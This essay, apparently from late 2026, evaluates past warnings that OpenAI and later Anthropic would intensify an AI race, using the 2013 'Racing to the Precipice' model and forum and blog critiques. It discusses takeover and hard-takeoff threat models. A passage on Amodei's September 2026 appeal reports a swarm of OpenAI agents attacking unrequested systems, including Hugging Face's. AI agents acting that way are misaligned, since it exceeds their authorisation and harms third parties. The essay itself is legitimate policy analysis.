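| Claim in the 2015 essay | What had happened by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers were already competing hard | Competition grew, and OpenAI cited it in 2023 as a reason for secrecy | Right, but mostly an observation about 2015 |
| Published results help less careful developers catch up | Several groups soon copied GPT-2, and open-weight models stayed about six months behind closed ones | Partly right: others did catch up, careful or not |
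| The most careless developer then sets the pace | Well-funded laboratories with closed models set it | Wrong so far |
| AI passes from below to above human level very quickly | AI improved over years, through a long series of models | No hard takeoff so far, though progress was fast |
| Powerful AI is hard to control | Alexander wrote in 2026 that "nobody knows how to align AI" | Right that the problem is hard; no AI takeover has happened |
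| Concentrated power matters far less than extinction | Nothing that has happened could settle this | A value judgement, not a prediction |

The grade for the fourth prediction could still change. No hard takeoff had happened by 2026, but the essay gave no date, and one may happen later.

Alexander has since changed his view of openness and now describes himself as neutral about open weights. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had opposed OpenAI's original plan because he and others "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had pictured AI as "algorithms that could simply leak", so that anyone with a copy could become a leading lab. People who download a model can use it, and even retrain it for hacking, but they can't easily turn it into something better than the best closed models. He also takes concentrated power more seriously than he did in 2015, and grants that open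 weights might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

Alexander was a little hard on his younger self about scaling. His 2015 essay suggested that developers might get from modest AI to superintelligence largely by adding zeros, which fairly describes much of what followed. OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. But Alexander missed the expense. In his story, Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and puts them in "his supercomputer", as if he would already have one big enough. In practice, each added zero costs a great deal of money, which keeps most careless people from competing. Hibbard predicted this obstacle three months after the essay appeared, and Bostrom had written that computing power would matter more if everyone had the same algorithms.

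### A danger that OpenAI mostly avoided

A more basic problem with counting the essay as a successful prediction is that Alexander warned about what would happen if OpenAI gave everything away, and OpenAI didn't. It published a good deal in its early years, and the GPT-2 paper presumably helped the groups that copied the model, so the mechanism he described did operate on a small scale. But GPT-2 was far too weak to be dangerous in the way he meant, and by the time OpenAI had much more powerful models, it was keeping them to itself.

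Competition grew anyway, as OpenAI raised billions of dollars, built larger models and sold access to them. Rivals did not need OpenAI to publish its weights or methods to see that the products worked and that customers would pay, or to use that evidence to raise money.

A defender of Alexander can reply that a warning isn't wrong just because people acted on it and avoided the harm. Some of OpenAI's founders took the reasoning behind the warning seriously. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, Sutskever accepted that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. This reply answers the charge that events refuted Alexander, but it doesn't confirm his prediction. OpenAI also gave other reasons for its secrecy, citing misuse for GPT-2 and both competition and safety for GPT-4.

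The defender has a better argument if we replace the hard takeoff with Bostrom's scenario, in which a leading developer needs six months to finish its safety work. If Alexander's 2026 estimate is right, open-weight models would also need roughly six months to catch up with a leader that stopped. *Unbundling AI Openness* warns that adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars, and cites China's DeepSeek-R1 as a system that rivals American ones. So openness, though perhaps not OpenAI's, has probably made it harder for a careful developer to pause. How much harder is unclear, because a leader that paused would also have to worry about closed rivals, some of which are much less than six months behind.

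Alexander's description of the race has held up best. In 2015, he feared that developers would "throw every other value under the bus just to avoid being overtaken". Many critics of OpenAI would describe its later conduct the same way.

However, Alexander attributed the race to other teams and saw OpenAI as a desperate response to it, so he was not predicting that OpenAI would behave like this. In a 2017 blog post, Ben Hoffman made a different claim, that OpenAI would itself make the race worse. If Alexander was right that competition was already intense before OpenAI had done anything, that counts slightly against blaming OpenAI for it.

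He also did not foresee OpenAI's commercial turn. He quoted Altman's remark that OpenAI, unlike Google, did not have to enrich shareholders, and didn't challenge it. The essay has nothing about investors, products or whether the nonprofit would last. The commenters Goertzel was answering came closer by predicting that profit would let big companies dominate, although they were talking about the industry in general.

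Alexander wanted OpenAI to share less, yet some people who cite him as having seen the trouble coming also complain that OpenAI abandoned openness. If the founders had followed his advice from the start, they would have published fewer papers and withheld GPT-2 for longer, but they could still have created the for-profit arm, taken Microsoft's money and raced to build GPT-4.

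## Who warned that OpenAI would intensify a race, and how firmly?

While Alexander objected to what OpenAI planned to publish, other critics objected to its existence because they thought another well-funded laboratory would push every developer to hurry. They could draw on a mathematical model that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, had published two years before OpenAI's launch.

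### A model of racing from 2013

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

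In the model, how much a team will risk depends on its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

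Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that one of them considers lowering its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, where µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. That makes the expected cost ε/*n*. The teams settle where gain and cost are equal, because none of them can then do better by changing only its own safety level (a Nash equilibrium):

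*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

When µ = 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent.

The risk is higher still if the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk with two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers in 2013 effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI.

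Adding teams to a race can make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many competitors.

These percentages follow from deliberately simple assumptions and are not forecasts. The model takes the number of teams as given, so it can't be used to predict whether founding one laboratory will inspire others. In the example above, a second team raises the risk from zero to 50 percent, because a lone developer has no reason to cut corners, while a sixth raises it only from 80 to 83 percent. A newcomer might do no harm if it made the teams less hostile, since three teams with an enmity of two-thirds choose the same safety level as two teams with an enmity of 1. Under this model, to conclude that OpenAI would make matters much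 worse, a critic had to think that it would have few serious competitors and would do little to improve relations between them.

People who worried about AI risk could easily have learned of the model from *New Paper*, a blog post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI announced the model because Shulman had worked on it while there. The main practical recommendation from the model was to encourage teams to merge and to build trust between them.

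### First reactions, December 2015

On the day OpenAI launched, someone posted its announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. One commenter thought that publishing deep learning research would not help safe AI any more than it helped AI in general. The commenter also wrote that OpenAI's founders did not seem to know what they were doing, but after someone complained about the wording, changed it to say that the strategy "might be counterproductive".

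Another commenter contrasted MIRI, which worked on safety, with OpenAI, which was "trying to actually speed up the research of strong AI". Someone else said that if OpenAI was going to speed up AI without much thought for safety, it was more important than ever to give MIRI money quickly. One reader had already raised a quarterly donation to MIRI by 5 percent of their income. MIRI itself, however, publicly welcomed the new laboratory in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). Another person wanted a single organisation to control all work on safe AI because they feared that rival projects would build AIs that went to war with each other.

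Others in the thread were hopeful. One thought that OpenAI seemed "deeply invested in avoiding an AI arms race", and that this might be worth some extra speed in the short term. This commenter also suspected that the field lacked talented people more than money, in which case another billion dollars would not speed it up much, but ended by saying it was too early to tell.

These commenters were right that OpenAI would speed up AI, but this was close to a description of its plan. Speeding up research is also different from starting a race, and none of them said that DeepMind or anyone else would be less careful because of OpenAI.

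A blog post two weeks later, *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015), had a title that now looks prescient, but part of its reasoning turned out to be wrong. The post said that other methods were threatening to displace deep learning, and doubted that OpenAI could keep up with them all. Deep learning stayed dominant, and OpenAI became a leader by pursuing it on a larger scale.

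### Hoffman's two scenarios

The blogger Ben Hoffman made the case against OpenAI in much more detail in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, published in April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy's grant. He said at the start that even well-informed people should be very uncertain about AI, and that he wouldn't be surprised to change his mind. He then considered both the possibility that the research at OpenAI and DeepMind would turn out to matter for superintelligence and the possibility that it wouldn't.

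If it did, Hoffman argued, OpenAI's "very existence" made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. When DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it had time to stop and check its work before doing anything dangerous. A credible competitor close behind would put it under pressure to hurry. Each laboratory might also trust itself more than the other. If one skipped some safety steps to get ahead, the other could conclude that its own AI was probably safe and had better come first. Hoffman also took up Alexander's point that published results would help less careful competitors catch up.

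Both critics worried mainly about a hard takeoff. If progress stayed gradual, Hoffman wrote, people might have plenty of time to correct their mistakes.

In the other scenario, the two laboratories' methods would "tap out" long before superintelligence. OpenAI would do harm by drawing resources away from groups that worked on the long-term problem, such as MIRI and FHI. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI and two similar groups combined. Karnofsky would spend time on OpenAI that he could have spent on other safety work. Talented people who wanted to help would find an organisation that mostly made AI more capable, and might never hear of the alternatives. Hoffman still thought OpenAI's published research could be very good for the world in this scenario, but he objected to presenting it as a way to make superintelligence safe.

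Hoffman wrote of the diversion of resources, "Personally I consider this the more likely scenario." People who now cite the post for its warning about a race often leave this out. He gave no percentages, but he evidently thought OpenAI's research was less than 50 percent likely to matter for superintelligence. He said only that a race would be "more likely" if it did, so his probability for a race caused by OpenAI must have been lower still.

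A danger this serious can deserve weight even if it is unlikely, so the post supports the claim that a careful funder should have considered a race. It is much weaker evidence that Hoffman foresaw what happened.

### Would anyone defend OpenAI's founding idea?

Hoffman also reported discussing OpenAI with many people who worked on AI risk. They often tried to make the best case for it, but he hadn't found anyone who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI "as conceived" was a good idea.

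If most informed people privately doubted the plan in 2017, that could be better evidence of foreseeability than Hoffman's own argument, because the doubts did not depend on one unusually perceptive critic. But Hoffman was describing conversations with people he knew, and the question was whether they would defend the original idea, not the laboratory as it then was. One person replied that OpenAI was no longer the organisation its founders had first described, because safety-minded staff had made openness a low priority.

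Other people defended OpenAI once the post was public. Jeffrey Ladish thought it wise, given the uncertainty, to have a laboratory guided by people close to AI safety, because other researchers would listen to an organisation that made real technical progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* defended the founding idea, calling a nonprofit AI laboratory better than trusting Google not to be evil. Hoffman's report therefore suggests that doubts were common in his circle, but not that all informed people agreed.

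### How many competitors were there already?

Several replies disputed Hoffman's picture of a two-way contest. One commenter on his blog called it "just a factually inaccurate premise", and pointed out that Facebook's AI lab, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu had been doing advanced research before OpenAI existed. Facebook's lab described human-level intelligence as its goal. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind might be less special than he had thought, and that Hassabis might just be good at self-promotion. But he noted that Open Philanthropy also seemed to consider DeepMind the only other serious player.

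This disagreement matters a lot in the 2013 model. If DeepMind was effectively alone, OpenAI was the second team, which adds 50 percentage points of risk in the worked example. If the other four laboratories also counted, OpenAI was the sixth team and added about 3 points.

Andrew Schreiber accepted that an arms race was "brewing" but thought DeepMind had done far more to cause it. In 2016 its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Schreiber expected governments and scientists in China, Japan and South Korea to respond with large investments. Another commenter said AlphaGo had been directly cited as a reason for a Korean investment in AI. On LessWrong, a sceptic expected the real rivals to be secret American and Chinese government projects. Someone replied that fewer competitors would still make a settlement easier to negotiate.

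Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI and Hoffman's former housemate, agreed that more groups are generally harder to coordinate, but thought Hoffman had overstated the effect. He found it nearly as plausible that one more group would improve coordination, provided its intentions were good enough. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's place if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive. Christiano thought few people in that position would decide against starting a competitor just because another competitor makes things worse, other things being equal. He therefore suspected that the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to a good outcome.

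In the model's terms, he was betting that OpenAI would reduce enmity by enough to make up for the extra team. Some evidence for this came in June 2017, when another commenter linked to joint safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. Four years later, Bova and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why a promise to share the gains might help too. If competitors pledge to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, each has less to fear from losing and takes more care, but only if the pledge is credible and all of them join.

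In his reply to Christiano, Hoffman moved further from the warning that people now remember. If OpenAI was just one laboratory among many, he wrote, its main effect would be "eating up unjustified buzz". He thought this would slow both AI and AI safety, but safety more. He also thought it over 50 percent likely that MIRI was right that advanced AI would need a different kind of safety work. In that case, he thought, OpenAI might lead people to work on the easier problem and mistake it for the harder one.

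### The price of the board seat

Later that month, Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money for the seat, and he thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the money OpenAI expected to have, so he reasoned that OpenAI hardly needed it. Some people had used the same figure to call the seat cheap.

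Commenters suggested other explanations. OpenAI's billion dollars had been pledged but not necessarily paid, so $30 million might have mattered in the short term. The grant might have been a three-year trial. Or OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat to make it easier to refuse other organisations. One commenter doubted that OpenAI needed an endorsement, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted.

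Hoffman answered that the grant looked bad whether or not the money mattered. If it did, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that he thought increased the risk, and if it didn't, Open Philanthropy was still lending OpenAI its reputation. He worried that in about a year, people deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of grants and take it as a recommendation. Critics at the time rarely proposed alternatives, but Hoffman suggested that Open Philanthropy could learn about funding AI safety research by funding some of its own.

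This argument doesn't depend on a race and would apply even if OpenAI achieved nothing. It addresses Open Philanthropy's decision more directly than the warning about DeepMind does, because OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind before the grant.

### Later warnings, 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a LessWrong user asked whether the company's work might unintentionally increase the risk of human extinction. The worry was now more specific. The user thought that OpenAI's bet on making AI much more capable simply by making models larger might itself be dangerous.

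A former MIRI employee replied that the answer depended on what OpenAI was being compared with. If OpenAI vanished, the former employee argued, its researchers would probably do similar work elsewhere, perhaps with as much computing power. The former employee also thought that OpenAI had improved by becoming less open, and that people who took safety seriously should consider working there. Another reply said that hiring more people might make OpenAI both more competitive in a race and more likely to join one.

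Criticism was harsher in 2021, after Dario Amodei and other safety-minded researchers had left OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that OpenAI's launch had ruined humanity's chances of survival. He thought it had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation among developers. Some readers doubted that such cooperation could have lasted when AI was so valuable and cost so little to develop.

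A post that autumn asked why people worried about AI weren't panicking about OpenAI. It listed possible responses, such as ending donations, no longer advertising OpenAI's non-safety jobs, and organising Microsoft employees against the partnership. But its author said they were not advocating any of these.

Around the same time, another critic argued that there were two leading laboratories instead of one because of OpenAI, though more would probably have appeared anyway. This critic also blamed OpenAI for encouraging others to build language models by publishing how reliably they improve with size. In the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities, so this finding could have been dangerous even without the code.

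| Date | Warning | How OpenAI would do harm | Stated confidence | Time limit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | LessWrong comments | Speeding up AI more than safety | Mixed, often conditional | None | Give to MIRI, or put safety work under one organisation |
| Apr 2017 | Hoffman on racing | Ending DeepMind's lead and helping others catch up | The less likely scenario | None | None set out |
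| Apr 2017 | Hoffman on diversion | Drawing money, time and recruits from long-term safety work | The more likely scenario | None, only "in the long run" | MIRI and FHI, by implication |
| Apr 2017 | Hoffman on the board seat | Using Open Philanthropy's endorsement | Fairly firm | About a year | Open Philanthropy funds its own safety research |
| Aug 2020 | LessWrong question | Showing that larger models work | Posed as a question | None | One reply advised joining OpenAI |
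| 2021 | Yudkowsky | Destroying cooperation between developers | Very high | None | None set out |
| 2021 | Other posts | Adding a leading laboratory and publicising its methods | From hedged to alarmed | None | End donations and job adverts, listed but not advocated |

The most confident warning about racing came last, almost six years after OpenAI's launch and four after Open Philanthropy's grant. Its author could already see GPT-3 and the Microsoft partnership, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders or Open Philanthropy should have expected. It is still an early warning about what happened after ChatGPT.

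None of the warnings about racing had a deadline, which made them hard to prove wrong. If AI had advanced slowly until 2040, Hoffman could still have said the race was yet to come. The omission is understandable, given how little anyone knew about the pace of progress.

### How much of the later competition did OpenAI cause?

Competition did intensify. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, within ten weeks. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended merging teams to calm a race, but Google did so while trying to catch up.

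OpenAI also gave rise to other competitors. Former employees founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk began recruiting for his own laboratory to challenge OpenAI. Hoffman had expected new competitors to grow out of OpenAI's published research, but these two came from people who had helped build OpenAI and then fallen out with its leadership.

It is harder to show that developers took less care as a result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Both suggest that competition makes it harder to be careful, but neither shows how much of the pressure came from OpenAI.

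Amodei's appeal prompted a new model of racing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms can each change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a sprint. Two evenly matched firms may both pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race once it is far beyond that point. They are more likely to race if they care less about future profits, and under some conditions they never stop. So whether a second leading laboratory causes a race depends partly on how patient the laboratories and their investors are, a factor Hoffman did not discuss.

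The best evidence against OpenAI is the timing of Google's chatbot. Google had the laboratories, the money and the basic technology, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT models, in 2017. Yet it announced Bard only after ChatGPT had succeeded, which suggests that OpenAI changed Google's priorities. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that many other companies were already investing heavily in AI before 2015, and that AlphaGo drew attention to the field, especially in Asia, without any help from OpenAI. OpenAI probably made the race more intense and brought it forward, but it would have happened anyway. Nobody can say how many years earlier it began, because that depends on what Google and OpenAI's researchers would have done if OpenAI had not existed.

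The releases that hurried OpenAI's rivals may also have had some benefits. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judged OpenAI a net positive for reducing the risk of catastrophe, mainly because it had released useful but visibly fallible products, which gave the public an early warning and let people discuss the dangers of AI in concrete terms.

The scenario Hoffman considered less likely has turned out closer to the truth. The research at OpenAI and DeepMind did not stall, and it led to far more general AI than most people expected in 2017. But a reader who trusted his estimate of the odds would have worried more about MIRI's funding than about a race with DeepMind, and one who accepted his reply to Christiano might have expected OpenAI to slow AI down.

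## What was said against Anthropic as a safety-minded competitor, and can it be graded yet?

When Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, people worried about AI had been arguing for years over whether a new laboratory would make the others hurry. OpenAI's history gave them another reason for concern, because it too had begun with a promise to put humanity first. But most written criticism of Anthropic dates from after November 2022, when ChatGPT's success made the race obvious.

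### Objections from 2021 and 2022

The public record contains little criticism of Anthropic from its first two years. Nobody seems to have published a case against the company as detailed as Hoffman's 2017 case against OpenAI. Many people in AI safety welcomed Anthropic, recommended jobs there, or invested in it.

The clearest objection from the time came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk and decision theory. He turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which he says valued the company at $1 billion, because he did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He suspected that Anthropic had invited people like him partly to gain their implied endorsement. He doubted that it wanted them to hold it to account because, as he recalls, the manager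 of the investment vehicle would have held all the voting rights.

Dai's refusal was expensive. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was a $1 trillion public company by November 2026. An early stake would therefore have grown several hundredfold, even after dilution from later share issues. Dai says he does not regret the decision.

But Dai did not publicly explain his refusal to invest until 2023. When another forum user asked for earlier evidence that safety had been his reason, the oldest he could offer was a comment from that year. He had formed his opinion of Amodei's views from a private document about the importance of computing power, and thought it would be rude to discuss it openly. Hindsight could therefore have shaped his explanation, though not the refusal itself, and an investor who thought the price was too high would also have refused. His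 explanation is plausible, since he gave up a great deal and had complained in 2019 about how much discussion of AI happened in private documents. Even so, he was judging the founders' caution, not predicting a particular event.

Others had doubts in private. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate, and that he discussed it around that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The lack of published objections therefore doesn't show that everyone approved, but it leaves later writers with very few dated predictions about Anthropic to quote.

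### Why a safety company would build frontier models

In March 2023, Anthropic gave its fullest early explanation for working at the frontier, meaning on the most capable models in existence. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. In its view, researchers who avoided the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

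Anthropic also hoped to change how its competitors behaved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and match its practices to avoid losing staff and customers. He said that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

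The objection is that a competitor good enough to influence the others is also good enough to frighten them. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though he says the company has made many mistakes.

Anthropic's supporters could defend it as Christiano had defended OpenAI in 2017, by arguing that this particular competitor would do more good than harm. The field was also fairly crowded by 2021, and in the 2013 model of racing, a newcomer to a crowded field adds little risk.

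### The plea not to release Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If the aim was to avoid starting a race, this was a sacrifice, although nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

In early 2023, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, asked Anthropic not to release Claude. Its one-sentence explanation was that a release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. One reader thought that Anthropic's staff were probably weighing this already and didn't need an anonymous post to remind them. Another disliked the post but thought somebody should write a longer version, because newcomers to AI safety tended to trust Anthropic by default.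 The poster also disliked the post and had deleted most of it, but felt that someone had to make the point.

Anthropic released Claude that March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The plea was a less early warning than it looks, because Microsoft was already backing ChatGPT and Google had rushed to announce Bard. The author was describing a race in progress and predicting that one more product would make it worse. It is hard to tell whether Claude sped up Google and Microsoft in 2023, since both had strong reasons to hurry without it.

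### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Several people say Amodei had led them to expect more restraint. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested, reportedly got the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed this with Amodei in late October 2022 and gave the most detailed account. As he understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to release first.

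Anthropic's early releases fitted this description. Claude 2, released in 2023, was weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself described as an advance on the state of the art. Its later releases have regularly surpassed the best existing models.

Some employees have said that restraint was what the company was generally trying to do at the time, never a commitment. The difference matters because a company can reasonably change a plan when circumstances change, but people may have given money or taken jobs because of a promise. Amodei probably said something close to what three people remember, since they are unlikely to have all misheard him in the same way, but their recollections can't establish whether he presented it as binding. No written promise has come to light, and the 2021 funding announcement referred to building and deploying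 more capable systems.

If Anthropic did drop a plan that its supporters were relying on, it should have told them. But dropping it silently would be better evidence of poor candour than of a foreseeable failure, because investors who believed the assurance in 2021 or 2022 had a reason not to expect a race.

### The indictments of 2025

Two long critiques of Anthropic appeared in 2025. One argued that its founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start, meaning they had sped up AI while believing they were making it safer. Most of its evidence came from their time at OpenAI. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, but then directed its research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several future Anthropic colleagues also published measurements of how reliably language models improve with size, which showed competitors where to invest.

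The critique considered three justifications for this work:

- **Someone else would have done it anyway.** The critique pointed to Google's hesitation before ChatGPT, and its author guessed that OpenAI had brought such a product forward by at least a few years.
- **Careful researchers should get ahead and use the lead to make models safe.** In practice, the critique argued, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 soon after building it, and its publications helped others to follow.
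- **Steady progress is safer than a sudden jump.** If powerful chips pile up while AI research stands still, a later developer could put them all to use at once. The critique pointed out that a reckless company could use the same argument to excuse any amount of speed.

The case is stronger against the founders' work at OpenAI than against their decision to leave. If they had already started the race by 2020, founding Anthropic did not start it. But the evidence bears on what Anthropic's backers could have foreseen. The papers on GPT-3 and scaling were public in 2021, and they showed that this team's particular skill was making models larger and more capable. A backer who expected Anthropic to stay behind the frontier had good reason to ask how it would do so. Supporters could answer that a company planning to study frontier models needed these people.

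The other critique dealt with Anthropic's governance and conduct. It criticised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, for choosing directors who had experience growing technology companies but no obvious record in AI safety. It also described severance agreements that barred some departing staff from criticising the company or mentioning the ban. A former employee confirmed signing one. After a critic made the terms public, Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing such terms and would not enforce them.

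Much of the rest concerned promises and laws. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The first version committed the company to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions dropped this commitment, and according to the critique Anthropic did not announce the change. In May 2025, a week before releasing a model that required stricter security, the company narrowed its promise to protect against theft by its own employees.

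In 2024, Anthropic also sought changes to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes. The company wanted the state to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, arguing that safety practices were too new to write into law. The critique replied that the law punishes reckless driving before anyone gets hurt. By its count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met three and refused one. Anthropic then wrote a mildly favourable letter but did not formally support the bill.

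Some of the critique's other allegations rest on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check them. The changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy are easier to check because anyone can compare the published versions. Both critiques also contain concessions. According to the one on the founders, Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, and according to the one on governance, other AI companies had mostly behaved worse over regulation.

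### Replies from an employee, an investor and other defenders

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to the critique of the founders that many of its factual claims were wrong and some of its sources unreliable. The employee didn't have time for a full answer, but disagreed with the critique on basic questions, such as whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. The employee had also written down grounds for quitting, before joining or as new issues arose, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement.

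Commitments like these protect against the gradual excuse-making that critics fear only if outsiders or the employee can tell when one has been broken. One critic asked what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. Another accepted that the Trust had formal power over the board but doubted that it used this power independently of Anthropic's executives.

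Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, argued in reply that its founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that ordinary venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start. He gives much of his wealth to AI safety and thought his donations would be most useful if AI advanced quickly, which is also when the investment would pay best. He accepted that having investors who shared his concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit. He also thought it was fair to object that a person should consider what would happen if everyone who reasoned the same way made the same choice. But a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

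A critic of Tallinn's reasoning argued that early endorsements matter more than early money. The critic said that many of the first employees, whose work made the company valuable, joined because people they trusted on safety approved of it. The critic added that a large stake gives an investor a reason to keep quiet about the company's faults. Tallinn's argument answers the charge that his money sped up AI, but it doesn't fully answer these two points.

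Another defender argued that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to build AI, the people who remain will worry less. That would be a lot to give up for what this defender expected to be a small delay. The argument depends on how small the delay would have been. Refusing looks wise if one fewer leading laboratory would have meant years of extra time, but if it would have meant only weeks, it mattered more who was doing the work.

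### Calls to slow down, 2026

In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and warned that no company or country could easily slow down alone. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of Google and Meta had also signed.

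Amodei went further in September, when he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees, and called for coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

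He also denied that he should have said this sooner. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A critic who wanted a pause in 2023 could reply that governments need years to negotiate, so they should have started before the danger was close.

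On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that called this a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had gone public eleven days earlier after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

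The delay may slow AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. Amodei also promised that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which could matter more. Based on Lifland's model, continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

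### Vindication or influence?

People on both sides now cite the same events.

| Event | Read as vindicating the critics | Read as good influence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, then released it in 2023 | It joined the race as soon as a rival had started one | It gave up the chance to go first |
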